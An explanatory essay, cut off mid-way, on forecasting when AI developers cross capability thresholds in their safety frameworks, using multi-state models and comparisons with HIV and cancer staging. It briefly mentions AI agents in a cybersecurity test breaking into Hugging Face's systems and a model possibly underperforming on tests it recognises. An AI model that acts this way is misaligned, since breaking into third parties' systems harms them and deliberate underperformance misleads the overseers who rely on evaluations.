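# Forecasting AI capability thresholds with multi-state models

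## Capability levels in AI safety frameworks, and the comparison with disease stages

A multi-state model is a statistical model of something that moves between a fixed set of states over time. Medical statisticians use these models to forecast how soon patients with a progressive disease will pass from one stage to the next, and how many will be in each stage a year or five years from now. AI developers sort their AI models into capability levels, much as doctors sort patients into disease stages, and each higher level requires stronger safeguards. If capability levels resemble disease stages closely enough, multi-state models could forecast when a developer will reach its next level.

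The levels come from safety frameworks, which are documents in which developers set out which dangerous abilities they test for, how much of each ability their ordinary protections can handle, and what they will do when a model goes past that point. These are company policies, and the companies revise them often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

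A capability level is a band of ability in one risk domain, such as cybersecurity. A threshold is the written condition that separates one level from the next. A crossing is the moment a developer's best model first meets a threshold, whether or not anyone has noticed. A declaration is the developer's dated public statement that a model meets the threshold, or that the company is treating it as if it does. A crossing and its declaration can be months apart. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that by 15 July 2026 Anthropic had crossed a threshold it did not declare until November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers concerned leaned towards thinking it had not crossed the threshold by that date.

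### Three frameworks

Of these frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* looks most like a ladder. It tracks three domains: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each domain has a High level and a Critical level above it. In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. These descriptions come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published alongside the model.

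According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity, in many well-defended real systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, including the company's own training runs and internal use.

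Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and for more than two years the policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The name is a little misleading, because an ASL is a package of safeguards. The policy listed capability thresholds separately, and a model that crossed one had to move up to the matching package. An earlier edition of the policy let Anthropic deploy a model past the relevant threshold only if the ASL-3 safeguards were already in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that the model didn't need stronger ones.

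Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is no longer organised around ASLs. It lists four thresholds, and for each one it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Two of the thresholds are successive levels of chemical and biological weapons capability. At the first, a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons. At the second, a model can stand in for the scarce experts a team would need to make novel ones. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly sabotage the work of the organisation that relies on them.

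The remaining threshold, automated research and development, matters most for what follows. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at double its baseline pace and the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the speed-up. Double the pace means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each ordinarily triple in a year, the combined "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Progress at double the rate would then be about 81-fold in a year (nine times nine), rather than 18-fold.

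Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework's Critical Capability Levels mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no mitigations. They cover areas including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Google also sets alert thresholds somewhat below the critical levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

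### The declarations so far

| Developer | Domain | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards activated | May 2025 |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | High | July 2025 |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | High | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Critical | 1 September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Threshold met | 10 November 2026 |
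| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | High | 17 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | All domains | No critical level reached (Gemini 3 Pro) | Status at November 2025 |

In September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Two days later it published the model's system card, which rated the model High in biology and chemistry and below High in self-improvement. Within eleven weeks, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was rated High in self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that this is the first model at that level that the company has deployed externally, which leaves open the possibility that an internal model reached it sooner. GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, falls short of High in self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports. Both models are Critical in cybersecurity. Biology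 is still at High, sixteen months after OpenAI first used that level there.

Anthropic's November entry differs from the others because the company declared a threshold met without naming a model that meets it. It made the declaration in an amended share prospectus, based on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold. The ASL-3 entry is also less definite, because Anthropic activated those safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them.

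Google's row is a status and not a declaration, and it is a year old.

Entries from different companies also measure different things. ASL-3 and OpenAI's High in biology are similar in that both concern help for people without specialist training, and the two companies declared them within about two months of each other. The two November entries are only a week apart but have less in common. Anthropic's threshold, on the path it used, requires the pace of AI progress to double. In its 2025 text, OpenAI set High in self-improvement at roughly the effect of giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anyone who forecasts "the next level" therefore has to specify the company and the domain.

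### HIV, and the words that medicine supplies

HIV destroys CD4 cells, a kind of white blood cell that helps coordinate the immune system. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stages the infection in adults mainly by the number of these cells per microlitre of blood. Patients with 500 or more are in stage 1, those with 200 to 499 are in stage 2, and those with fewer than 200 are in stage 3, which is AIDS. Certain serious infections also put a patient in stage 3, whatever the count. Without treatment, the count tends to fall over the years, and the patient moves through the stages in order.

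Doctors want to know how long a patient with stage 2 HIV has before stage 3, which begins when the CD4 count falls below 200 cells per microliter of blood. Below that count, infections that a healthy immune system would control become dangerous, and doctors prescribe drugs to prevent some of them. People chose the cutoff of 200 on a continuous scale, but treatment changes there.

In a multi-state model, each stage is a *state*. The patient is in exactly one state at any time, and the list of states is fixed in advance. In the AI version, a developer in one domain replaces the patient, and its state is the level of its current best model. The state usually changes because the developer trains a better model, not because an existing model moves up a level. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI was therefore in the Critical state for cybersecurity and the High state for both biology and self-improvement,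 and a forecaster would track the three domains separately, like three patients.

The *transition rate*, which statisticians also call a hazard or an intensity, is the chance per unit of time of moving from one state to another, given that the move has not happened yet. Suppose a developer in a single domain can be at level 0 (below High), level 1 (High) or level 2 (Critical), with invented transition rates of 0.8 a year from level 0 to level 1 and 0.5 a year from level 1 to level 2. A rate of 0.8 a year means that a developer still below High has about a 1.5 percent chance of crossing into it in any given week. It does not mean an 80 percent chance of crossing within the year. Unlike a probability, a rate can be greater than 1, such as 3 a year if things move fast enough.

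*Sojourn time* is the time spent in a state before leaving it, such as the years an HIV patient spends in stage 2 before entering stage 3. In the invented example, if the rates never change, the average sojourn is fifteen months below High and two years at High, though any single sojourn could be much shorter or longer. The real record has one completed sojourn between two named levels, which is OpenAI's time at High in cybersecurity before it reached Critical. It lasted between six and seven months, measured from one declaration to the next because the crossings themselves have no dates. OpenAI's sojourn at High in biology is already more than twice as long and has not ended.

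The *horizon* is the length of time that a forecast covers. The question "Will this patient reach stage 3 within two years?" has a horizon of two years. The probability would be higher for the same patient with a horizon of five years, so a probability of crossing a threshold is almost useless unless the horizon is stated.

### Why a developer needs a date

A doctor who expects an HIV patient's CD4 count to drop below 200 next year can prescribe a drug that already exists. An AI developer that expects a model to reach a capability threshold is often in a worse position, because it still has to develop the safeguards.

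ASL-3 gives some idea of how long safeguards take to prepare. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that its teams were still building the deployment safeguards. It planned controls on who could use the model and how, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). It also listed many security measures, including a rule that access to the model's weights would need more than one person's approval. Anthropic activated ASL-3 seven months later, which is if anything an underestimate of the time needed, since the work had begun before October and many of the security measures were already running.

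The automated-research threshold shows a similar gap. Anthropic's planned measures for it include "moonshot" security projects, meant to find unusual ways of protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic reported on 2 April 2026 that it had launched these projects, a little over seven months before it declared the threshold met. Such projects also need much more work after they are launched.

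The process was faster for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. It designated Astra Critical 25 days later and released it two days after that. In the meantime, it tightened isolation and encryption, extended monitoring to all agentic uses of the model, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It paused some training for a different reason, an incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

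A developer may still need forecasts even if it can do what OpenAI did in the Astra case: test its models, notice that one may be Critical, stop, and have safeguards ready within a month. OpenAI had already been strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. It also had to stop work because the warning came late, which a developer under more competitive pressure might be less willing to do. And at Critical the safeguards have to cover development, so a developer that waits for test results may already have done part of the training without them.

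This means that a useful forecast needs to look as far ahead as the safeguards take to build. If they take thirty weeks, the developer needs to know the chance of a crossing within the next thirty weeks, early enough to act on it. In the invented example, a developer below High has about a 1.5 percent chance of crossing each week. If it started building its safeguards today, it would have a roughly 37 percent chance of crossing during the thirty weeks before they were ready.

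OpenAI is already preparing for the Critical level in biology. It describes work on four threat scenarios, a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, and a growing list of safeguards it might use. Whether that work started early enough depends on how fast its models move from High to Critical in biology, and OpenAI has so far declared that move only in cybersecurity.

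## Are capability levels stages in the medical sense?

A forecaster who borrows a medical model takes on five assumptions: something definite moves from state to state, the states have an order, movement goes in one direction, the definitions of the states stay the same during the study, and there are many similar cases to learn from. Capability levels satisfy some of these fairly well if the forecaster chooses carefully what to follow. The assumption about fixed definitions causes the most trouble because companies keep rewriting their thresholds.

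### What moves

In a study of HIV, patients move between stages. Individual AI models, the obvious counterpart to patients, hardly ever change level after release, so a forecaster who followed them would see almost no transitions. For example, when OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at its existing level, and it will probably stay there for as long as anyone uses it.

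There are exceptions, because people find better ways to use an old model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) provided for preliminary tests of existing models as well as new ones, and treated six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements as grounds for a full assessment. Results also depend on access. OpenAI notes that Astra's published cybersecurity results came from Daybreak Blue, its restricted access programme for defenders, not the version ordinary customers get. Since safeguards are the response to a level, it makes sense to judge the level with good tools and without the restrictions on misuse.

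A government or a bank might care more about the best model anywhere, whoever built it, but nobody has defined levels for the whole industry. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the three leading companies' thresholds and found that OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, which has no cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while Google's threshold depends on how much extra harm to expect, so a model could meet the first without meeting the second. A forecaster would have to pick one company's definition and apply it to the other companies' models, which is hard for outsiders when the companies rely on internal tests.

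This leaves one developer's best model. The developer writes the definitions, runs the tests and has to build the safeguards, so the forecast is about the organisation that will act on it. "Best model" should include unreleased models, because OpenAI designated Astra as Critical before release and Critical safeguards apply during development.

Anthropic's automated-research threshold supports the same conclusion. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined it by what "a model" could do. The current version refers to the company's models collectively, or to the overall pace of progress, so no single model has to meet the threshold.

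The forecaster also has to choose a domain, since Astra is Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology. Combining OpenAI's three domains, each with three levels, would give 27 states, and OpenAI will probably never occupy most of them. Following each domain separately is much simpler, but the domains aren't independent. In August, OpenAI based its warning about Astra on gains in agentic coding as well as cybersecurity, and better coding also helps with AI research. If the chance of a crossing this year were 30 percent in each of two domains, the chance of both could be well above the 9 percent that comes from multiplying them.

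### Order and direction

OpenAI's cybersecurity levels have a clear order. A model can reach High by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and it is hard to imagine a model that met either condition for Critical but could not do this.

The order is less certain for Anthropic's two chemical and biological weapons thresholds. The upper threshold, replacing scarce experts, is more dangerous than the lower one, helping people with basic training, but it doesn't necessarily include the lower capability. A specialised AI model might be very good at designing a novel agent and quite bad at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. AI models could therefore meet the thresholds out of order, which a multi-state model with strictly ordered states cannot represent.

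HIV patients can return to an earlier stage when treatment restores their CD4 cells, and medical models often allow for this. An AI developer has fewer ways to return to a lower capability level. If OpenAI withdrew Astra from sale, it would remain in the Critical state, because it would still have the weights, know how to train another such model, and need safeguards for its own staff's use of the model. A forecaster would record a step down only if they were tracking what the public can use. Even if OpenAI deleted the weights, it would keep most of what it needed to reach the same level again.

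Correcting an evaluation changes what people know about a model without changing the model. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and that results on the new versions were in an appendix. Those tests don't determine the capability level, but a company could also find a fault in a test that does. If a faulty test had wrongly made a model look High, the forecaster should delete the recorded move to High. Adding a move back down instead would leave two transitions in the data that never happened.

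Scores can also fall from one model to the next. Anterola and colleagues follow Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people write protocols relevant to biological weapons. The measured benefit rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just below a signal that Anthropic had set at 2. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. The samples were small, so the dip may be noise, and a model that recognises a test may also underperform on it. Anthropic's declared level stayed the same. A developer's best model so far cannot get worse, so its capability level can only rise or stay the same as long as the definitions do not change.

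### Definitions that keep changing

Anthropic changed the meaning of "ASL" in October 2024, according to the changelog it publishes with its policy. The term had referred to both models and safeguards, but now referred only to safeguards. Anyone forecasting when Anthropic would build an "ASL-3 model" would have had to revise the forecast, because the policy no longer contained that category.

The same edition demoted autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, from a threshold to a "checkpoint". Reaching a checkpoint prompts further testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that these abilities, at the level it first set, did not need ASL-3.

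Version 3.0, released in February 2026, went further. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, while the new one does so only for the next level. Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to list specific controls for future levels. The new version also added a category for sabotage by AI systems and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, which left forecasters without a threshold to predict in that category.

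The automated-research threshold has changed most often.

| In force from | What would meet Anthropic's automated-research threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI systems that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| February 2026 | One threshold: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
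| April 2026 | The same threshold, reworded with some changes of substance |
| July 2026 | Models that could replace the research staff at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress plausibly due to automation |

In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other things slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace level. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace might just continue. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

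Each earlier wording lasted less than eleven months. In the invented example, a developer spends fifteen months below High on average, and then two years at High. If a company revised its thresholds as often as Anthropic has revised this one, the definition would usually change before the company crossed the threshold.

Rewriting the thresholds can move a developer to a lower state even when its models' capabilities haven't changed. The two thresholds of March 2025 allowed three states: below both, past only the lower one, and past both. When Anthropic merged the two thresholds into one on 24 February 2026, a company in the middle state would have dropped to the bottom one.

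The upper weapons threshold has also changed. In May 2025 it covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. By February 2026 the example was a moderately resourced team with expert backing, and the potential damage had to far exceed that of COVID-19. Under the current text, a model has to substitute for scarce specialists, and the potential damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The threshold now requires less potential damage but arguably more capability, so it isn't clear whether it has become easier or harder to meet.

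OpenAI has kept its definitions more stable. Its definition of Critical in cybersecurity dates from April 2025 and still applied, nearly word for word, when the company designated Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's time at High in cybersecurity, the only completed sojourn on record between two named levels, therefore began and ended under the same definitions. The definitions may still change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

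The timing of these revisions is also a problem. Cancer stages aren't revised because one patient is about to reach stage III, but a model's results can prompt a revision of AI capability levels. OpenAI announced its rewrite after finding that Astra might be Critical. In March 2025 Anthropic committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, so crossing a threshold was itself a reason to redraw the levels. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold met, because doing so would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause.

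### Stage migration

In medicine, the Will Rogers phenomenon is the change in statistics that occurs when patients change stage for reasons other than their health. *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The later patients had better six-month survival overall and in each of the three main stages, which made it look as if treatment had improved.

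Better imaging was much of the explanation. New scans found small, silent spread of the cancer that doctors would earlier have missed, so many patients who would once have been placed in a good stage were now placed in a bad one. These patients were sicker than the others in the good stage but healthier than the others in the bad stage, so moving them raised the survival rates of both stages without lengthening anyone's life. The later group also entered the statistics at a more favourable point in the illness, which made its overall survival look better. When Feinstein and colleagues sorted both groups by symptoms, which new scanners could not alter, survival was similar.

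The effect is called stage migration. It is also known as the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the comedian that people who left Oklahoma for California in the 1930s raised the average intelligence of both states.

Changing the definitions of stages can have the same effect as introducing new scanners. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* compares two editions of the international system for staging tumours. Switching to the newer edition moved 11.9 percent of patients to a different stage and artificially changed the survival rates for stages I and II. The new stages predicted patients' survival better than the old ones, but even a revision that improves the stages can make old and new figures impossible to compare.

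An invented example shows how this would work with capability levels. Five developers share one framework. Three are below High and will reach Critical in 36, 30 and 18 months. Two are at High and will reach Critical in 12 and 6 months. The average time left is 28 months for the lower group and 9 months for the upper one. A new edition of the framework then lowers the threshold for High, so the developer with 18 months left moves up to High. The average rises to 33 months for the lower group and 12 months for the upper one. Developers at both levels seem to be further from Critical than before, although none of them has changed.

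Redrawing a threshold also distorts transition rates. In the running invented example, a developer takes 15 months on average to reach High and another 24 to reach Critical, which correspond to rates of 0.8 and 0.5 a year. If the company lowers the threshold for High so that the developer meets it five months sooner on average, the two waits become 10 and 29 months, and the rates become 1.2 and about 0.41 a year. A forecaster who compared the rates before and after the change might conclude that progress towards High had sped up by half and that progress from High to Critical had slowed, even though the average time from the start to Critical is still 39 months.

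Stander and Stander (2010) offer a correction for medical data. They estimate the probability that a patient in each old group would belong to each new group, and use those probabilities to make the two sets of figures comparable. For a single AI developer, the correction could in principle be simpler, since each past model could be judged against the new wording. The company would have to do most of this itself because outsiders don't have the test results. Some old tests may not cover the new wording at all. Until the past models are reassessed, a forecaster should end one series when the wording changes and start another.

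That leaves even less data. Williams and Freund count twelve companies with frameworks of this kind, far too few to estimate rates the way medicine does. Pooling the companies' data would help only where their thresholds mean the same thing. Anterola and colleagues find that the lower biology thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind roughly agree, so there is some case for treating those three companies as similar patients. There is no other company to pool with OpenAI for its Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

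### Levels on a continuum

Anthropic itself has raised a more basic objection, that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It gave this reason in March 2025 for dropping a commitment to define the tests for each ASL before building models that needed the previous level. Its immediate point was that thresholds in different domains, such as biology and AI research, have no particular reason to be reached together, so bundling them into one numbered tier is artificial. Tracking each domain separately answers this version of the objection.

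A stronger version is that even within one domain, ability grows gradually and the levels are cutoffs that somebody chose. OpenAI's cybersecurity scores show what a forecaster loses by looking only at levels. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable systems. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent. Both models were below OpenAI's High level, so a multi-state model would show no transition between August and November. After seeing the scores, OpenAI began planning as if each new model could reach High, and it treated a model as High the following February.

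Medical stages also divide a continuum, as the CD4 cutoff of 200 does, and doctors find them useful because treatment has to change at some point. AI developers face similar go or no-go decisions, such as whether to start a final large training run or release a model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for these decisions for now, because estimates of risk are still too unreliable. A company that does this can use a forecast of capability levels to predict when its obligations will change, which a forecast of test scores doesn't directly provide.

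I don't think this reply settles everything.

 

The newer oesophageal cancer stages have boundaries based on survival data. By contrast, Anterola and colleagues judge that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Safeguards also change more gradually than the levels suggest. OpenAI strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch between February and September 2026, while the capability level stayed at High.

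A good measurement, where one exists, is worth keeping alongside the level. *Impact of tumour size on axillary involvement and distant dissemination* compared an earlier and a later group of breast cancer patients. The relative risk of metastasis between the groups was 1.29 when the researchers adjusted only for whether tumours were above or below 3 centimetres. It fell to 1.09, which could easily be chance, when they adjusted for actual tumour size, so most of the apparent difference had come from the coarse categories.

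AI has no measurement as dependable as tumour size or a CD4 count. In biology, Anterola and colleagues report that models have reached the ceiling on written questions about biological threats, while their measured benefit across the whole process of making a weapon remains low and uncertain. In cybersecurity, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. A forecaster extrapolating ExploitBench scores would have had to start again, even though the definition of Critical had not changed.

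## How transition rates become crossing forecasts

A transition rate describes what may happen at an instant, while a forecast covers months or years. Converting a rate to a forecast is easy for a single transition, but the result is harder to guess when there are two in sequence. In the invented example, a developer that starts below High has a 13.1 percent chance of reaching Critical within one year and a 35.5 percent chance within two.

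### One step

The invented developer moves from level 0 (below High) to level 1 (High) at a rate of 0.8 a year. If it could cross only at the end of each month, its chance of crossing each month would be 0.8 divided by 12, or 6.7 percent. The probability that it fails to cross twelve times in a row, and so stays below High all year, would be 43.7 percent. With weekly chances to cross, that probability rises to 44.7 percent, and with daily chances, to 44.9 percent. As the intervals shrink, it approaches exp(−0.8), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

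With a constant rate r, the chance of staying in the same state for a time t is exp(−rt), and the chance of leaving it within that time is 1 − exp(−rt). For the developer below High, that gives a 55.1 percent chance of reaching High within one year and 79.8 percent within two. The second year adds less because the developer may already have reached High in the first. If it hasn't, its chance over the following year is again 55.1 percent.

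*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same formula to the danger of losing control of AI. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a month for a year, the monthly hazards add up to 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The sum of the hazards over a period is the *cumulative hazard*. It replaces rt when the rate changes over time, as a later section discusses. The formula can also be inverted to find the cumulative hazard for a given probability, which is about 1.39 for a probability of 75 percent.

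### Two steps

To reach Critical within a year, a developer that starts below High has to cross two thresholds, and it has only the time left after the first crossing to make the second. Multiplying the one-year chance of the first step (55.1 percent) by the one-year chance of the second (39.3 percent, from the rate of 0.5) gives 21.7 percent, which is much too high because it allows a full year for each step.

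A better estimate splits the year into quarters by when the developer reaches High. The table treats each crossing into High as happening in the middle of its quarter.

| Quarter in which the developer reaches High | Chance of that | Months left | Chance of reaching Critical in the months left | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18.1% | 10.5 | 35.4% | 6.4% |
| Second | 14.8% | 7.5 | 26.8% | 4.0% |
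| Third | 12.2% | 4.5 | 17.1% | 2.1% |
| Fourth | 9.9% | 1.5 | 6.1% | 0.6% |

The last column adds up to 13.1 percent. Nearly half of that comes from the first quarter, since a developer that reaches High in November has little time to reach Critical by the end of December.

The exact formula comes from making the slices infinitely thin. Write a for the rate from level 0 to level 1 and b for the rate from level 1 to level 2. The chance of reaching High in a sliver of time ds around the moment s is a·exp(−as)·ds: the developer has to stay below High until s and then cross. It then has t − s left, in which its chance of reaching Critical is 1 − exp(−b(t − s)). Multiplying the two and adding up over every s from 0 to t gives

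P(level 2 by time t) = 1 − [a·exp(−bt) − b·exp(−at)] / (a − b).

Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, a standard introduction to these models, build their forecasts for transplant patients in the same way, adding up over the possible times of an intermediate event. For the invented developer at one year, the formula gives 1 − (0.8 × 0.6065 − 0.5 × 0.4493) / 0.3, which is again 13.1 percent. (If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. The right answer is then 1 − exp(−at)·(1 + at).)

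The chance of being at level 0 is exp(−at), and level 1 gets whatever remains.

| Time from the start | Level 0 (below High) | Level 1 (High) | Level 2 (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44.9% | 41.9% | 13.1% |
| 2 years | 20.2% | 44.3% | 35.5% |
| 3 years | 9.1% | 35.3% | 55.6% |

The probability of reaching Critical rises slowly at first. In the first month, the developer has a 6.4 percent chance of reaching High but only about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching Critical. Over short periods, the chance of completing both steps is roughly abt²/2, so doubling a short horizon roughly quadruples the probability. The chance of having reached Critical rises by 4.0 percentage points in the first six months and by 9.1 in the next six.

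A developer can reach Critical only from High, and it doesn't start there. At any moment, its chance per unit of time of reaching Critical is 0.5 times the probability that it is currently at High. That probability rises from zero to a peak of about 46 percent after 19 months, when the curve for Critical is steepest, and then declines as departures from High begin to outnumber arrivals.

A forecaster who ignored the intermediate level would overestimate the chance of reaching Critical early. The average time from the start to Critical is 39 months, which as a single constant rate is about 0.31 a year. That rate would give a 26.5 percent chance of reaching Critical in the first year, twice the correct figure. Over three years the error is much smaller (60.3 percent instead of 55.6), so the single rate is most misleading at the short horizons that matter for decisions about the next model.

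### The matrix of rates and the transition matrix

With more states, it becomes easier to put all the rates in one table. Jackson (2011), in *Multi-State Models for Panel Data*, describes the usual layout, which statisticians call Q. Each row is the state the developer is in now, and each column is a state it could move to. For the invented example, with rates per year:

| From | To level 0 | To level 1 | To level 2 |
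|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Level 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Level 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The off-diagonal entries are the transition rates. Each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that row's state, so every row sums to zero. Dividing 1 by the total rate of leaving gives the average stays of fifteen months and two years. The bottom row is all zeros because the example has no level above Critical and no way back down.

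A *transition matrix*, P(t), is a table of the probabilities of being in each state after a fixed time t, given the starting state. When the rates are constant, P(t) = exp(Qt). This is the one-step formula again, but the exponential of a matrix is more than the exponential of each entry. It is the sum of a series:

exp(Qt) = I + Qt + (Qt)²/2 + (Qt)³/6 + …

Here I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the powers use matrix multiplication. The top right entry is the probability of moving from level 0 to level 2 in one year. Its first two terms are zero, and the rest are 0.2, −0.087, 0.022, −0.004 and so on, which add up to 0.131. The 0.2 is the abt²/2 from the slow start of the curve.

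The full one-year matrix is:

| Starting from | At level 0 | At level 1 | At level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 44.9% | 41.9% | 13.1% |
| Level 1 | 0% | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| Level 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These rows add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding. The two matrices differ most in the top right corner, where Q has zero and P has 13.1 percent. The developer can't go straight from below High to Critical, but it can take both steps within a year.

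Jackson's data on 614 heart transplant recipients contain the same pattern. Doctors examined the patients about once a year for a disease of the coronary arteries, which the model divides into none, mild and severe. On 44 occasions, a patient with no disease at one visit had severe disease at the next. Jackson nevertheless set the rate from none to severe at zero, reasoning that these patients must have had mild disease in between. The fitted rates still give a patient without the disease a 1.5 percent chance of having severe disease a year later. (The paper's text mistakenly gives 15 percent, but the matrix below it has 0.0146.) Observing someone below a level at one visit and above it at the next therefore doesn't establish that they skipped it. A later section discusses this problem for capability levels.

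In *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*, Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017) warn against a common mistake in health economics, applying 1 − exp(−rt) to each rate separately. In the invented example, this mistake would give a 55.1 percent chance of being at High after one year. The correct figure is 41.9 percent, because some of the developers that reach High have moved on to Critical by then. The exact formulas get very long with four or more states, but free software, including Jackson's msm package for R, does the calculation numerically.

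### What a declaration changes

When the developer reaches High, the forecaster uses the second row of the matrix. The chance of reaching Critical within a year rises from 13.1 percent to 39.3 percent, although neither rate has changed.

The jump is larger at shorter horizons. Suppose the safeguards for Critical take thirty weeks to build, the same build time as in the earlier example. A developer below High has a 5.2 percent chance of reaching Critical in that time, while one that has just reached High has a 25.1 percent chance. A developer that waits for its first High model before it starts building them therefore runs about a one in four risk of having a Critical model before the safeguards are ready.

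A year without a crossing also changes the forecast. At the start, the forecaster expected the second year to add 22.4 percentage points to the chance of Critical. But if the developer is still below High when that year begins, its chance of reaching Critical by the end of it is only 13.1 percent, the same as it was a year earlier. The original two-year forecast was an average over three situations in which the developer might find itself after one year:

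- It is still below High (44.9 percent) and reaches Critical in the second year (13.1 percent of those cases), which contributes 5.9 percentage points.
- It is at High (41.9 percent) and reaches Critical in the second year (39.3 percent of those cases), which contributes 16.5 points.
- It is already at Critical, which contributes 13.1 points.

Together these make 35.5 percent. Once the forecaster knows which situation is the real one, the other two drop out.

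The forecast should change when a developer crosses a threshold, but the public sees the declaration, which may come later. With constant rates, this delay matters less than one might expect. If a developer declares High four months after crossing it, and is certainly not yet at Critical, its chance of reaching Critical in the next year is still 39.3 percent, because the time already spent at High does not affect the calculation. This is convenient, but it is also some reason to doubt the assumption of constant rates.

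### The Markov assumption

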